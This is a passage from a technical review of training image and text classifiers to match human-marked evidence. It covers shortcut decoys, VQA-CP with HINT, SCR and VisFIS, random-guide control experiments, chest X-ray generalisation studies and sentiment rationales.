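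Once they know of a decoy, Pahde and colleagues compute the direction that represents it inside the network. They use this direction to find more images with the decoy and to make heat maps that can serve as masks. For an artificial version of the microscope circle, the masks overlapped poorly with the true area because the networks responded mainly to the circle's edge. With exact masks, the penalty of Ross and colleagues reduced the networks' reliance on the inserted circle, and so did penalties on internal directions.

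The clearest successes of the pixel penalties all involve a decoy with a known position. The program that drew the grey squares recorded their positions, the flower measurements fill four known columns, and the agar is everything outside the leaf. These decoys are also separate from the evidence the network should use, so a mask can cover the decoy without covering the evidence. In a coloured digit or a brightened X-ray, the decoy and the evidence occupy the same pixels, so a mask over one also covers the other.

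## Visual question answering and the random-guide test

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a photograph, such as "What color are the bananas?" The main shortcut is in the question. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model can answer "yellow" without using the picture, and masking pixels cannot remove that shortcut. Researchers therefore marked the image regions that matter and rewarded the model for relying on them, hoping it would rely less on the wording of the question. Test accuracy rose by seven to ten points, but a later experiment produced the same rise with guides made of random numbers.

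### A benchmark where guessing fails

VQA models usually choose from a fixed list of a thousand or more candidate answers. People wrote the questions and answers in the standard dataset, and the answers follow strong patterns. The second version, VQA v2, weakens these patterns by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers, but some patterns remain. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) found that a model without access to the images scored 43% on VQA v2. Always giving the most common training answer for each question type scored 32%.

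Guessing works because the training and test questions follow the same patterns. Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged the data into a benchmark called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions by opening words and answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in one group if both answers are "white". They then put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. In the first version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Both sets have the same kind of photographs, and nearly every word in the test questions also occurs in training.

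On VQA-CP v2, the most-common-answer rule scored 9% instead of 32%, and the model without images scored 16% instead of 43%. Models that received the images also scored much lower. The best one Agrawal and colleagues tested dropped from 60% to 36%.

### HINT and SCR

The two best-known guided methods, HINT and SCR, both start from a network called UpDn (bottom-up top-down). An object detector first picks out a few dozen regions of the image and describes each with a list of numbers. UpDn combines these lists with the question and scores every candidate answer. The attribution map therefore has one score per region. If o is the score of the correct answer and Pᵣᵢ are the numbers describing region r, then

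αᵣ = Σᵢ ∂o/∂Pᵣᵢ

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, took their guides from an experiment in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened only the parts they needed to answer the question. These human attention maps, known as VQA-HAT, cover about 6% of the dataset. The guide score of a region compares the average attention inside its box with the average outside:

sᵣ = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

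Guide scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients can take any value, so HINT compares only their order. Its loss adds up the gradient differences over all pairs of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people:

HINT loss = Σ |αᵣ − αᵣ′| + λ × prediction loss

Here λ multiplies the prediction loss, and Selvaraju and colleagues set it to 10. Suppose three regions have guide scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and gradients of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The region with the highest guide score has the smallest gradient, so its pairs with the other two regions are in the wrong order. The explanation loss is the sum of the gradient differences in those two pairs, (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5.

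HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 39.5% to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues also trained UpDn's attention weights, which set how much each region contributes to the network's summary of the image, to match the human maps. That gave 39.4%, no better than the baseline. They argue that later layers can ignore the image summary however good the attention is. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

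Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a network can focus on the right object and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, UpDn focused on the banana but answered "hot dog", which was more common in training. Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), has two explanation losses. Write S(a, r) for the sensitivity of answer a to region r, a* for the correct answer, and I for a set of six regions that the guide marks as influential. The influence loss is

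min over r in I of Σ max( S(a*, j) − S(a*, r), 0 ), summed over the regions j outside I

This is zero as soon as one marked region matters at least as much to the correct answer as every unmarked region does. The guide can therefore include some irrelevant regions without doing harm. The self-critical loss then takes the marked region r* that comes closest to meeting this condition, and up to five wrong answers that the network currently prefers to the correct one:

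Σₐ w(a) × ( S(a, r*) − S(a*, r*) )

It makes the banana count less towards "hot dog" and more towards "banana". The factor w(a) is small when the wrong answer means nearly the same as the right one, as with "cattle" and "cow".

Wu and Mooney tried three sources of guides. Matching detected objects to the nouns in people's written explanations gave 49.5% on VQA-CP v2, and human attention maps gave 49.2%, against a baseline of 39.7%. Using only the nouns in the question and answer, which takes no extra annotation, gave 48.5%. On average, these guides contained little more than half of the objects in the human guides, yet the score was only about a point lower. That could mean the nouns make good guides, or that the content of the guide hardly matters.

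### The same losses with meaningless guides

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested the second possibility. They trained UpDn in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it with HINT on the examples that had human attention maps, or with SCR on those that had written explanations. They then repeated the fine-tuning with three other guides:

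- irrelevant: each region's score s becomes 1 − s, so the least relevant regions score highest
- fixed random: each region gets a random score between 0 and 1 and keeps it
- changing random: each region gets a new random score in every pass through the data

The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP v2 over five runs. The 40.1% baseline comes from the paper's own run of UpDn, so it differs slightly from the earlier figures.

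| Guide | HINT: training | HINT: test | SCR: training | SCR: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Changing random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Human guides added 8 points with HINT and 9 with SCR, and every meaningless guide came within 0.2 points of that, even the random guide that kept changing which regions it pointed to. The differences between the human guide and the others were not statistically significant (p was at least 0.3), while every version differed clearly from the baseline. The networks also tended to get the same questions right. The human-guided version of HINT and each of the other three versions were either both right or both wrong on about 90 to 92% of test questions.

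Accuracy on the training set fell by 8 to 14 points in every case. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the losses act as regularisation, meaning they keep the network from fitting the training data so closely. A network that fits the answer patterns less closely does better on VQA-CP, where those patterns mislead. It should do worse on VQA v2, where the patterns still hold in the test, and both methods with human guides did lower accuracy there, from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQA v2, but they fine-tuned on the whole training set there, including examples without attention maps.

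Most of the improvement on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so a network scores higher just by answering "no" less often. UpDn got 41% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 65% for HINT and 70% for SCR with human guides.

If regularisation explains the gain, a loss with no guide at all should produce it too. Shrestha and colleagues tried one that pushes the score of every candidate answer towards zero, including the correct one:

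total loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ × BCE(scores, 0)

Fine-tuning with binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual prediction loss for this network, gave 48.9% on the test with a fixed 1% of the training data and 48.2% with all of it. Training accuracy fell to 78.0% and 75.7%, respectively.

The reason this loss works is less clear, and calling the effect "regularisation" does not fully explain it. For an answer that is correct a fraction t of the time, the total loss is lowest when the score is t/(1 + λ). Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the answers stays the same, and a network trained to that minimum would answer just as before. The gain must therefore arise during a short period of fine-tuning, before the network reaches that minimum.

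### How far the inference reaches

The experiment rules out better grounding (reliance on the relevant parts of the image) as the reason for the higher overall scores of HINT and SCR on VQA-CP. Human guides did move the networks' maps slightly towards the guide, but this shift didn't raise overall accuracy. With HINT, the rank correlation between the network's sensitivities and human attention was 0.10 after training on human maps, 0.05 after training on fixed random ones and 0.01 for the baseline. Human guides also gave the largest share of correct answers that depended most on one of the three most relevant regions, although that share was only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR.

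Although overall accuracy was equal, results differed by type of question. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human guides, 46.4% with irrelevant ones and 45.1% with random ones, while the baseline scored 47.2%. Human guides may therefore have helped a little on these harder questions, but the gain over the baseline was only 0.8 points, and the significance tests covered only overall accuracy. Networks trained with random guides offset their lower score on these questions by doing better on yes/no questions, with 74.7% against 70.3% for human guides.

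*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020, including Shrestha and Kanan) shows how easy it is to raise the yes/no score. Answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. A program that ignores the image and draws answers at random from the inverted training frequencies gets 83% of yes/no questions right. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings by test accuracy, which favours whatever amount of interference with training scores best on this test set.

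Teney and colleagues also point out that the examples with human attention maps happen to have answers distributed more like those in the test set, so fine-tuning on them might help regardless of what the guide contains. This possible leak can't be the whole explanation, because the loss that pushes scores to zero worked on random subsets of the data.

### VisFIS and its four objectives

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted this criticism and looked for losses that would pass the random-guide test. Their guide divides the regions into important and unimportant ones. Write x_imp for the input with the unimportant regions blanked out, and x_unimp for the input with the important ones blanked out. VisFIS (visual feature importance supervision) adds four objectives to the prediction loss:

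| Objective | Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | cross-entropy between f(x_imp) and the correct answer | Answering correctly from the important regions alone |
| Uncertainty | divergence between f(x_unimp) and a uniform distribution | Having no preferred answer when the important regions are missing |
| Invariance | sum of absolute attributions on unimportant regions | Low sensitivity to unimportant regions |
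| Alignment | negative cosine similarity between attribution map and guide map | An attribution map proportional to the guide |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the input and don't need an attribution map. Invariance and alignment act on the input gradient, and invariance closely resembles the masked penalty of Ross and colleagues.

Ying and colleagues used CLEVR-XAI, GQA and VQA-HAT. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, with an exact mask for every question. GQA has real photographs and automatically generated questions, with a record of the objects each question refers to. They changed the answer frequencies between training and test, as in VQA-CP, but chose their settings using separate data that had the training frequencies. The table gives UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy.

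| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no guide | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT loss, real guide | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR-type loss, real guide | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS, real guide | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random guide | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Under these conditions, the HINT and SCR losses did no better than training without a guide. VisFIS did better on all three datasets, and the gain disappeared when the guide was random, so the content of the guide mattered here. With LXMERT, a stronger network, the gain on CLEVR-XAI was smaller, with accuracy rising from 73.8% to 74.8%.

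The random guide, however, is itself harmful in this experiment. It often hides the objects a question is about, but the sufficiency loss still trains the network to give the right answer, which it can then do only by guessing from the question. On CLEVR-XAI, the 10.5-point gap between the real and the random guide therefore combines the benefit of a good guide with the harm of a bad one. A fairer baseline uses no guide and hides a new random selection of regions each time. The real guide beats that baseline by 4.7 points.

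Ying and colleagues also randomised the guide for one objective at a time while keeping the real guide for the other three. On CLEVR-XAI, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with a random guide for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. Sufficiency also gave the clearest gains when Dembinsky and colleagues retested all four objectives on images with planted shortcuts. With a random guide for invariance, accuracy was 44.2%, slightly higher than with the real one. Invariance used alone had raised accuracy from 36.8% to 38.9%, but given this result, a random guide might have done the same.

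Before crediting a guide with a gain, researchers need to run the same loss on the same examples with a random guide. If the gain remains, the guide's content didn't cause it. If the gain disappears, they also need a run with no guide, to separate the benefit of the real guide from the harm done by the random one. The Toy Color experiment by Ross and colleagues had this kind of control built in, because marking different pixels led the network to learn different rules.

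### Plausible maps and correct answers

Selvaraju and colleagues had assumed that accuracy improves because the network's attribution maps come to resemble people's. Ying and colleagues checked this on 4 million predictions from CLEVR-XAI. For each prediction, they measured the map's plausibility by its rank correlation with the guide, and its faithfulness by the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Among the most faithful maps, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

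This is to be expected, since only a faithful map shows which objects the network relied on. The result is a correlation, and Ying and colleagues don't claim that making a map more plausible improves the answer.

Average plausibility is a poor predictor of a model's accuracy. Across models, the correlation between the two was only 0.14, and the margin of error was larger than that. The full VisFIS model had the highest accuracy, but its average plausibility was 22.7 (on a scale where perfect agreement is 100), lower than the ordinary network's 28.8. Training with the alignment objective alone gave the most plausible maps, at 37.2, but accuracy was about 2 points lower than with VisFIS.

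Direct tests of behaviour were not much more informative. Ying and colleagues measured, for example, how often a model answered correctly from the important regions alone. When they tried to predict each model's out-of-distribution accuracy, ordinary test accuracy alone gave a correlation of 0.86, and adding the behavioural measures gave 0.85.

### Guides that point to missing objects

A guide that marks the correct part of a photograph can still be wrong for UpDn, because the network receives only what the object detector found. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, a guide that marks the cow's position trains the network to answer "cow" from a region whose input does not represent a cow. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that all the relevant objects were correctly detected for only 30% of their GQA training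 questions. The usual method of making the guide, which matches regions by position alone, marked 5.4 regions per question as relevant. Requiring the contents to match too reduced this to 2.6.

Reich and Schultz used the dataset's annotations to insert missing objects and correct mislabelled ones in the training inputs, but left the test inputs unchanged. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy on the test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant.

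| Loss | Original inputs, guide by position | Repaired inputs, guide by position | Repaired inputs, guide by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 55.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

For models trained without an explanation loss, repairing the inputs added 6.6 points. On repaired inputs, VisFIS with the better guide added another 6.3, compared with 1.7 on the original inputs. In the last two columns, which differ only in the guide, the more accurate guide improves VisFIS by 2.4 points but HINT and SCR by less than 1 each. This fits the earlier finding that those two losses make little use of the guide's content. The repairs did not consistently help on VQA-HAT, where it is harder to establish which objects are relevant because the object annotations cover only 80 kinds of object and many of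 the questions require common sense.

In a second 2024 paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz asked whether the benchmarks require grounding at all. They sorted answers by correctness and by whether each answer depended on the relevant objects. On VQA-CP v2, UpDn answered 14% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly without it. A higher score on VQA-CP is therefore weak evidence of better grounding, whatever method produced it.

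They also built a test that is hard to pass without grounding. It keeps the question but changes the relevant object in the network's input, for example from a cat to a dog or a bird, so the correct answer changes too. UpDn answered 40% of the questions correctly with the original inputs and 16% with the altered ones. Only 4% of its answers on the altered inputs were both correct and badly grounded. Training on repaired inputs, without an explanation loss, raised accuracy on the altered inputs from 16% to 64%. The repairs relied on the same annotations that supply the guide maps, so here the annotations were very useful for correcting the input.

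## Chest X-rays where better maps did not mean better generalisation

In visual question answering, the main shortcut was in the wording of the question. A chest X-ray classifier usually receives only the image, so its shortcuts must be in the image, and masks should have a better chance of helping. Radiology researchers had already used attribution maps to explain why networks fail at new hospitals, for example by pointing to a map that highlighted the patient's shoulder instead of the heart or lungs.

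Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected to find that networks that generalise well have attribution maps that highlight the correct anatomy. If so, training a network to ignore everything else should improve both its maps and its accuracy on new data. The two improved together on a synthetic task, but not on real X-rays.

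### Five ways to use a mask

Viviano and colleagues compared five methods on the same 18-layer network. Each method needs masks only during training, and the finished network classifies whole images.

Two of the methods penalise input gradients outside the mask. One is the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The other is GradMask, which Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, designed for images with outlined tumours, reporting 1 to 3% better test accuracy. With y₀ and y₁ for the scores of the two classes and m for a mask that is 1 in the relevant region, its explanation loss is

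‖ (1 − m) ⊙ ∂|y₀ − y₁|/∂x ‖

A background pixel that raises both scores equally costs nothing, because it doesn't affect which class wins.

Two other methods work on the network's internal activations and use no attribution map. ActDiff (activation difference) runs each image through the network twice, once whole and once with the background scrambled, and penalises the distance between the activations o at a late layer:

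‖ o(x) − o(x with scrambled background) ‖

Viviano and colleagues scrambled the background by shuffling its pixels into a new random order each time. This destroys every shape but keeps the average brightness, so ActDiff does little to stop a network from using background brightness. The adversarial version trains a second network to detect from the classifier's activations whether the background was scrambled, while the classifier is trained to prevent that detection.

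The fifth method simply trains on scrambled images.

To score a map, Viviano and colleagues kept its highest-valued pixels, as many as the mask contains. They then divided the area where these pixels overlap the mask by the total area the two cover together. A perfect map scores 1. If the mask covers a fraction p of the image, a random map scores about p/(2 − p), which is 0.33 when the mask covers half the image and 0.05 when it covers a tenth.

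### A decoy that changes sides

In the synthetic task, each image contains either one or two crosses, and the network has to tell which. In all 500 training images, a small box appears at the bottom right when there are two crosses and at the bottom left when there is one. In the test images, the corners are swapped. An ordinary network learned to use the box and scored an AUC of 0, meaning that it rated every one-cross image as more likely to have two crosses than any two-cross image. Guessing would have scored 0.5.

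ActDiff, the adversarial method and training on scrambled images all taught the network to count crosses, although the adversarial method was much harder to train. Both gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best scores.

Overlap and AUC rose together across the runs overall, but networks trained on scrambled images were an exception. They counted the crosses correctly, yet their maps still highlighted the box, which the networks had never seen in training. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it.

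### Hospital and camera view as shortcuts

The first medical task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest from Spain and ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each collection supplied half of the images in every set. In training, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. In the validation and test sets, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from the NIH.

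The second task was to detect pneumonia. An X-ray beam can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the two views look different. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia images had one view, and in the test set 90% had the other.

When disease was unrelated to hospital or view, an ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.93 on the first task and 0.76 on the second. The table shows the results when they were correlated. The figures are averages over ten runs, with overlap measured on integrated gradients.

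| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the hospital task, ActDiff and GradMask greatly improved the maps but raised AUC by only 0.03 to 0.04, about as much as individual runs varied. Training on scrambled images gave the highest AUC and changed the maps little, but it still recovered less than a third of the AUC that the ordinary network had lost.

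On the view task, ActDiff had the best AUC and the worst overlap. GradMask raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. A network can reach 0.49 just by no longer using the view, without learning anything about pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues plotted overlap against AUC for every run and found no clear relationship on either medical task. Across the six averages in the table, the correlation is about 0.5 for the hospital task and −0.1 for the view task. Six points are too few for a reliable estimate, and there may be a weak link on the hospital task. The view task is also a limited test because no method produced good maps there. Overlap was 0.02 to 0.08, which is roughly what a random map would score against a small box.

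The methods could also do harm when there was no shortcut to remove. When disease was unrelated to hospital or view, ActDiff lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the first task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the second. GradMask left AUC almost unchanged on both tasks, though it improved the maps on the first.

### Shortcuts with no location

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a specific location in the image. When it doesn't, a mask can't separate the shortcut from the evidence, as with the brightened hand X-rays. In the average images for the view task, the sick and healthy groups differed strongly in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso when pneumonia was correlated with view. A network that used only the lungs could still infer the view and use it to predict the disease.

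*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how widely such information is spread. Networks trained on PadChest images with a black box over the lungs still detected all five diseases far better than chance, with the lowest AUC, 0.74, for pneumonia. A radiology resident found only two of 35 cases of disease in images without lungs.

Some of the shortcuts were easy to see on an attribution map, such as one network's use of pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. Other maps highlighted the edges of the image for no visible reason. Sourget and colleagues point out that a map of a single image may be unable to show some shortcuts, such as noise that a particular scanner adds across the whole image.

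They also trained networks on the lungs alone and tested them on whole NIH images. The AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.53, compared with 0.72 after training on whole images. This is weak evidence that removing the background is useless, because the lungs-only networks were not trained on whole images.

A shortcut with no location needs a different kind of guide. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, found that shortcuts spread across an image affect different network layers from shortcuts confined to one spot. They train a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the full, contaminated data while matching the teacher's predictions at several layers. In many tests the student did about as well as a network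 trained entirely on clean data. The method needs no masks or description of the shortcut, but someone still has to assemble the clean images.

### Poor masks, noisy gradients and tuning

Poor masks could also explain why better maps did not improve generalisation. On the hospital task, the mask was the same circle for every image, chosen to exclude the edges. High overlap with it therefore shows that the network used the middle of the image, but not whether it used the heart. The pneumonia boxes were more specific but also contained healthy tissue.

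Noisy gradients are another possibility. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, replaced the input gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from a class score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

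Rⱼ = Σₖ ( aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ) × Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of input j and wⱼₖ is its weight in unit k. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8, they receive relevance of 6 and 2. The explanation loss penalises relevance outside the lungs relative to the relevance inside them.

Bassi and colleagues trained on X-rays in which different diagnoses came from different collections, then tested on images from other hospitals. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the diagnoses.

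| Training | COVID-19 task | Tuberculosis task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.550 | 0.663 |
| Lungs cut out before classification | 0.645 | 0.576 |
| LRP penalty | 0.773 | 0.738 |

The LRP penalty raised F1 by 0.227 on the first task and 0.172 on the second, on images from hospitals not used in training. Spatial masks can evidently help when much of the shortcut lies outside the lungs. An earlier study cited by Bassi and colleagues had shown that COVID-19 data was likely to contain such shortcuts, since a network could identify the source of an X-ray even after the lungs were removed from the image.

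The type of map also mattered. Bassi and colleagues planted decoy shapes in the background of training images, then changed what the shapes indicated in the test. On X-rays, a 121-layer network scored 0.775 with the LRP penalty, but only 0.417 when the penalty used the gradient multiplied by the input instead. On dog photographs, a 19-layer network scored about 0.55 with either map. This fits their argument that gradients are too noisy in very deep networks, although the two tests also used different images.

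Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results of Viviano and colleagues. Their network had only 18 layers, and ActDiff and the adversarial method don't use gradients as maps.

It is also unclear how much of the LRP penalty's gain came from ignoring the background. The network that received only the lungs could not use the background either, yet it scored 0.128 lower on the COVID-19 task. Bassi and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from the outline of the lungs. The penalty might also act as general regularisation, as HINT and SCR did. Training a model with random masks would have tested this, but their comparison did not include one.

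Tuning is a more serious problem for the X-ray experiments of Viviano and colleagues. They chose each method's settings using validation images in which the correlation was reversed, as it was in the test images. A developer would have to collect such images from elsewhere. In a further experiment, the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, and every penalty had a weight of 1. GradMask still raised AUC on the hospital task from 0.64 to 0.74, but on the view task it scored 0.37, the same as ordinary training.

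On both tasks, the search set the weight of Ross and colleagues' penalty to 0.0001, the lowest value allowed. The resulting scores are therefore weak evidence of what a strong gradient penalty would do.

ActDiff's result on the view task is harder to interpret. When Viviano and colleagues allowed much smaller penalty weights, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.71 with a weight of about 10⁻¹², which should have almost no effect. They suspect that ActDiff is unusually powerful on this dataset, but its learning rate was also nearly 600 times lower than the ordinary network's, which could account for some of the gain. The search for the ordinary network covered the same range of learning rates, so the cause remains uncertain. If the penalty was not responsible, we can learn little about guidance from the study's most striking result, although it would still show that a network can generalise much better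 without a better map.

### Maps as a warning at a new hospital

Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that attribution maps can identify networks that will generalise poorly. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether maps could serve a related purpose, revealing a network's individual errors. They trained two networks on NIH images, without using maps to guide the training, and tested them at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi.

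They divided the share of the attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. For each disease a network reported, they checked whether this ratio was higher for correct reports than for false alarms.

For the convolutional network, the map's AUC was 0.484 at the NIH, no better than guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better, at 0.646 and 0.685. Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence made the detector slightly worse in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted it at the NIH, where, at a given level of confidence, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi such predictions were more often right.

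The chest is a large area, so this measure can't distinguish a map that highlights the diseased part of a lung from one that highlights a healthy part. The usual advice to check whether a network "looks at the lungs" has the same weakness.

### Recent gains and their controls

Recent studies of guided training on chest X-rays often report better maps, better accuracy or both. A study can credit the guide with better generalisation only if it also trains models with no guide and with a random guide, as in visual question answering, and tests them all on images from another hospital.

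*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) compared seven explanation losses on X-rays from Hanoi that radiologists had marked with boxes, and found better maps at comparable accuracy. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) handles images that show several diseases at once. Each disease gets its own Grad-CAM map, and the loss penalises the share of the map's strongest attribution that falls outside that disease's boxes, but doesn't require the map to fill them.

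Faruqui and Dubey's experiment shows how easily a loss can move a map while barely improving the predictions. With one convolutional network, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, while F1 went from 0.690 to 0.692. Even the smallest loss weight they tried raised the share to 0.553. Across three transformer networks, the change in F1 ranged from −0.014 to +0.037. Each result comes from a single run, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. They did not test a random guide. They also caution that better agreement with the boxes doesn't establish that the maps are faithful.

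Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, add two terms to the prediction loss. One rewards agreement between the network's attention maps and regions marked by experts. The other needs no annotation and penalises similarity between the maps for different diseases:

loss = prediction loss + α × disagreement with experts + β × similarity between diseases' maps

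They tested each term separately, with five runs per version.

| Training | Test AUC | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 88.1% | not given |
| Expert regions only | 88.4% | 66.9% |
| Separate maps only | 89.3% | 67.6% |
| Both terms | 89.3% | 69.4% |

The expert regions raised AUC by 0.3 points on their own and didn't raise it further when added to the other term. They may have helped F1, but the gain of 1.8 points is about as large as the spread between runs. Shu and colleagues ran a control without the guide, and its results suggest that most of the AUC improvement didn't depend on what the experts had marked. They didn't try random regions. All the test images came from the same dataset, so their claim of better generalisation rests on a smaller gap between validation and test scores and on tests with added noise.

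In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested a network at other hospitals. They tracked the eyes of eight radiologists and residents who repeatedly read the same 80 X-rays, and blacked out the areas each reader had not looked at. They trained the network on these images, then froze its main layers and trained a new final layer on whole X-rays to grade the severity of lung disease.

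Training with gaze on all eight readers' images raised F1 by 7.5 percentage points over training without gaze. On one external collection, gaze from every group of three or more readers improved AUC, by 1.9 to 4.2 points. On another, no such group's gaze made a significant difference, and networks trained on a single reader's gaze did 1.4 points worse on average. The benefit also depended on the network. Four of the five convolutional networks gained more than 10 points of F1 on the original task, while one of the two transformers got worse on every measure.

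Kittisut and colleagues compared eight single readers, four groups of readers and a baseline without gaze, but did not test a version with random areas blacked out. Hiding parts of an image is a common form of regularisation, so the gain may not depend on where the readers looked. Larger groups also supplied more training data, from about 700 blacked-out images for one reader to 5,685 for all eight, which could explain part of their advantage.

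## Text classifiers trained on human rationales

A text classifier's input is made up of separate words, so a guide can mark the evidence exactly, whereas a box on an X-ray also includes healthy tissue. A rationale is the set of words a person marks as the reason for a label. Researchers usually call training on rationales "explanation regularisation".

### Comparing attention with marked words

In the film review "the plot drags but the cast is wonderful", labelled positive, a person might mark "the cast is wonderful" as the rationale. The explanation loss compares these marks with an attribution map that gives each word a score.

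Most of these classifiers are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each position in the text has a list of numbers, which every layer updates using the lists at other positions. Weights called attention, which add up to 1, set how much each of those lists contributes. The classifier computes its answer from the list at an extra position, the summary token. The attribution map that takes the least computation is therefore the summary token's attention to each word in the last layer.

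Attention adds up to 1, so the guide r must too. Each of the four marked words gets a target of 1/4 and the others get 0. A common explanation loss for n words is the mean absolute error:

explanation loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ | aᵢ − rᵢ |

If the model spreads its attention, a, evenly over the eight words, each gets 1/8. Every word is then off by 1/8, and the loss is 0.125. The loss reaches zero only when each marked word gets 1/4. The other common map, input × gradient, multiplies the input gradient by the input.

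### Reports of better accuracy on new sources

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough case that rationales improve accuracy on text from new sources. They trained BigBird, a transformer, on short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), then tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews (Movies). They compared three ways of computing the attribution map and six explanation losses. The table gives accuracy with mean absolute error as the explanation loss, averaged over three runs.

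| Map and guide | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Attention, human rationales | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Attention, word list | 94.4% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| Input × gradient, human rationales | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Input × gradient, word list | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |

Guidance made almost no difference on SST but raised scores by as much as 6 points elsewhere. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best version raised F1 on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.2% to 55.3%.

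The word-list guides mark every word in a general sentiment dictionary, whatever the sentence. They did about as well as rationales for individual reviews, so the gain didn't depend much on having a person consider each review. The unguided model's accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across its three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the largest gain.

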